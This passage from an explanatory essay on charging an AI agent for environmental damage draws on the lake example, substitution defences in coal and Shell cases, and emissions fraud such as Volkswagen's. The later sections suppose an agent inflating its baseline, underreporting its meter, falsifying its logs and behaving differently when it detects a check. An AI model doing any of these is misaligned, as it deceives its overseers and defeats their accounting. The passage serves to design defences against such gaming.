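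The shares also depend on whether copies of an agent are removed separately or together. If six of the ten polluters are instances of one agent, removing each instance alone gives six shares of 0, while removing all six together lowers the total to 8 and gives the agent a share of 100.

### The substitution defence

Coal companies have often argued that if they don't mine the coal, someone else will. Lawyers call this argument market substitution, and its critics call it the drug dealer's defence. In the lake example, the argument would be that the farm or the factory would take whatever water the agent left. If they took the full 2 units, the agent's pumping would not change the damage, and its counterfactual effect would be zero instead of 36.

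Courts have disagreed about this argument, especially in Australia. The Queensland Land Court repeatedly applied it when approving coal mines until shortly before 2023 (Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy, 2023, *Market Substitution, Climate Change and Coal Royalty Revenue in Queensland and NSW*). Courts in New South Wales and the United States rejected it. The best-known rejection came in 2019, over a plan to mine 21 million tonnes of coking coal at Rocky Hill in New South Wales. Chief Judge Brian Preston dismissed the argument as "speculative and hypothetical", according to the Australian magazine Eureka Street, and refused to assume that new mines abroad would replace the coal.

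A later challenge to the argument failed. The claimants' case, set out on their campaign site, Living Wonders, was that a mine is responsible for the harm its own coal does, whatever other mines might do. In October 2023, Australia's Federal Court upheld the environment minister's decisions on two mine expansions, according to Mining Weekly's *Australian court backs coal mine expansions in key climate case*. The judge also said that the case raised issues for parliament to consider.

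The developer of a mine in Cumbria, England, claimed that its coal would cause no net increase in global emissions. The High Court cancelled the mine's planning permission in September 2024. Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission* explains that this was partly because the court found the minister's treatment of substitution (whether the mine's coal would replace other coal) inconsistent and irrational. The ruling concerned the minister's reasoning, so it left open whether better evidence of substitution could succeed.

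Shell had more success in the Netherlands, though only on appeal. In 2021 a district court ordered it to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. According to Columbia Law School's *Milieudefensie v Shell* (2024), the district court held that substitution "cannot be readily assumed". The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024, mainly because it found no scientific consensus on a percentage cut for a single company. It also accepted part of the substitution defence.

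According to the Hague Court of Appeal's judgment in *Shell plc v Milieudefensie* (2024), about two thirds of the customer emissions that Shell reported came from oil and gas that other companies had produced and Shell resold. Shell could have complied with the order by reselling less, but another trader would probably have taken over those sales. Shell's economic expert cited the 2001 collapse of Enron, a large energy trader, which had affected the spot oil market for only a few months.

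The environmental groups replied that Shell was harder to replace than Enron because it owned tankers, refineries and storage terminals. They also cited research estimating that if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for each unit the country didn't produce. The judges thought this had little bearing on one company's sales, but agreed that other suppliers would find it harder to make up for a limit on production than for a limit on resale. By October 2026 the case was before the Dutch Supreme Court (Donovan 2026, *Big Oil on Trial*).

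Australia's highest court ruled on customers' emissions on 7 October 2026, though on a different point. A planning commission had approved an expansion of the Mount Pleasant coal mine that would add 870 million tonnes of carbon pollution, 98% of it from burning the exported coal. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds* that the judges ruled three to two that the approval was invalid, because the commission hadn't considered conditions to minimise those emissions. A lower court will decide whether new conditions would make the approval valid, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *MACH Energy Australia Pty Ltd v. Denman Aberdeen Muswellbrook Scone Healthy Environment*.

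Substitution matters when predicting what a decision will change, but not for every question about responsibility. The Dutch appeal judges had to compare the world with and without an order, because an order that changes nothing doesn't help the people who ask for it. They could accept that reselling less oil might achieve nothing and still hold that Shell had a duty to help limit climate change. Likewise, a designer deciding whether an agent should pump needs to know what the others would do. That information isn't needed for a report on who drained the lake, because the report divides the damage by how much water each user actually drew.

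The American estimate suggests that substitution is usually partial. If it applied to the lake, the agent's 2 units would add only 0.4 to 1.2 units to the total, and its counterfactual effect would be about 8 to 23 instead of 36. An agent that gains 30 would then pump. That might be the right decision, but it depends on a guess about other people's behaviour, and the agent has an interest in overestimating substitution. It is safer to assume no substitution unless there is evidence for it, as Preston did. If the likely substitute is another copy of the same agent, the designer should reject the substitution defence and remove all the copies together when calculating the counterfactual.

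Other actors can also exploit an agent that takes their reactions into account. Suppose the agent gains 40 from its water, and the farm threatens to draw an extra unit if the agent pumps. Pumping would then raise the total from 8 to 11 and the damage from 64 to 121, so the agent's charge would be 57 instead of 36, and it would give up the water without the farm having to carry out its threat. A charge that holds the others' pumping fixed would prevent this, but it would also ignore real reactions.

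### Influencing the account itself

So far the agent has changed its charge only by changing what it does to the lake. Changing the baseline, the meter or the model may be easier, and some polluters have done so.

The Clean Development Mechanism, which let industrialised countries earn credits for emission cuts elsewhere, had an exploitable baseline. Chemical plants received credits for destroying HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when they make a refrigerant. Data from some plants suggested that they produced more of the gas when they could earn credits for it and less when they couldn't. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. An agent could inflate its baseline in the same way if its default action were its own average pumping from last year, since heavy pumping that year would make later pumping look normal. A default that the agent's behaviour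 can't change, such as leaving the pump off, avoids this.

Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect when they were being tested. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx that US rules allowed.

False reports can also come from a whole industry. Governments agreed to end production of CFC-11, which depletes the ozone layer, by 2010 and reported almost none after that. In 2018 scientists found that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The official figures agreed with each other, so only air measurements could expose the error.

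The lake example shows why. Suppose the agent draws 2 units but reports 1. If the designer calculates the damage from the reports, the total is 9 and the damage is 81. The Aumann–Shapley rule charges the agent 9 instead of 20, and the three charges sum to exactly 81, so the account passes the completeness check. The rule also charges the farm and the factory less, 27 and 45 instead of 30 and 50, so they have no reason to complain.

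If the designer instead measures the damage directly and divides the full 100 in proportion to reported use, the agent still gains, because its charge is only 11.1. But the farm's charge rises to 33.3 and the factory's to 55.6, so both have a reason to check the agent's meter. An independent reading of the water level would also show that the users had taken 10 units, though they reported only 9.

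The agent might also influence the model. If the simulator's estimate of how quickly the lake refills comes from the agent's own logs, false logs could make the lake look more resilient and lower everyone's charge. The precautions that the Bonn experts recommended for climate models would help here. They wanted several models to run the same calculation, with their code open to inspection, and considered it essential that the models reproduce the observed record of the atmosphere and climate. The equivalent check for the lake is to compare the simulator's predictions with water levels from a gauge that the agent can't access.

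If a gauge works only at known times, an agent could change its behavior at those times, as Volkswagen's software did during emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess NOx in 2014 by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software didn't detect a test. A designer can similarly check the pump's flow at times the agent can't predict.
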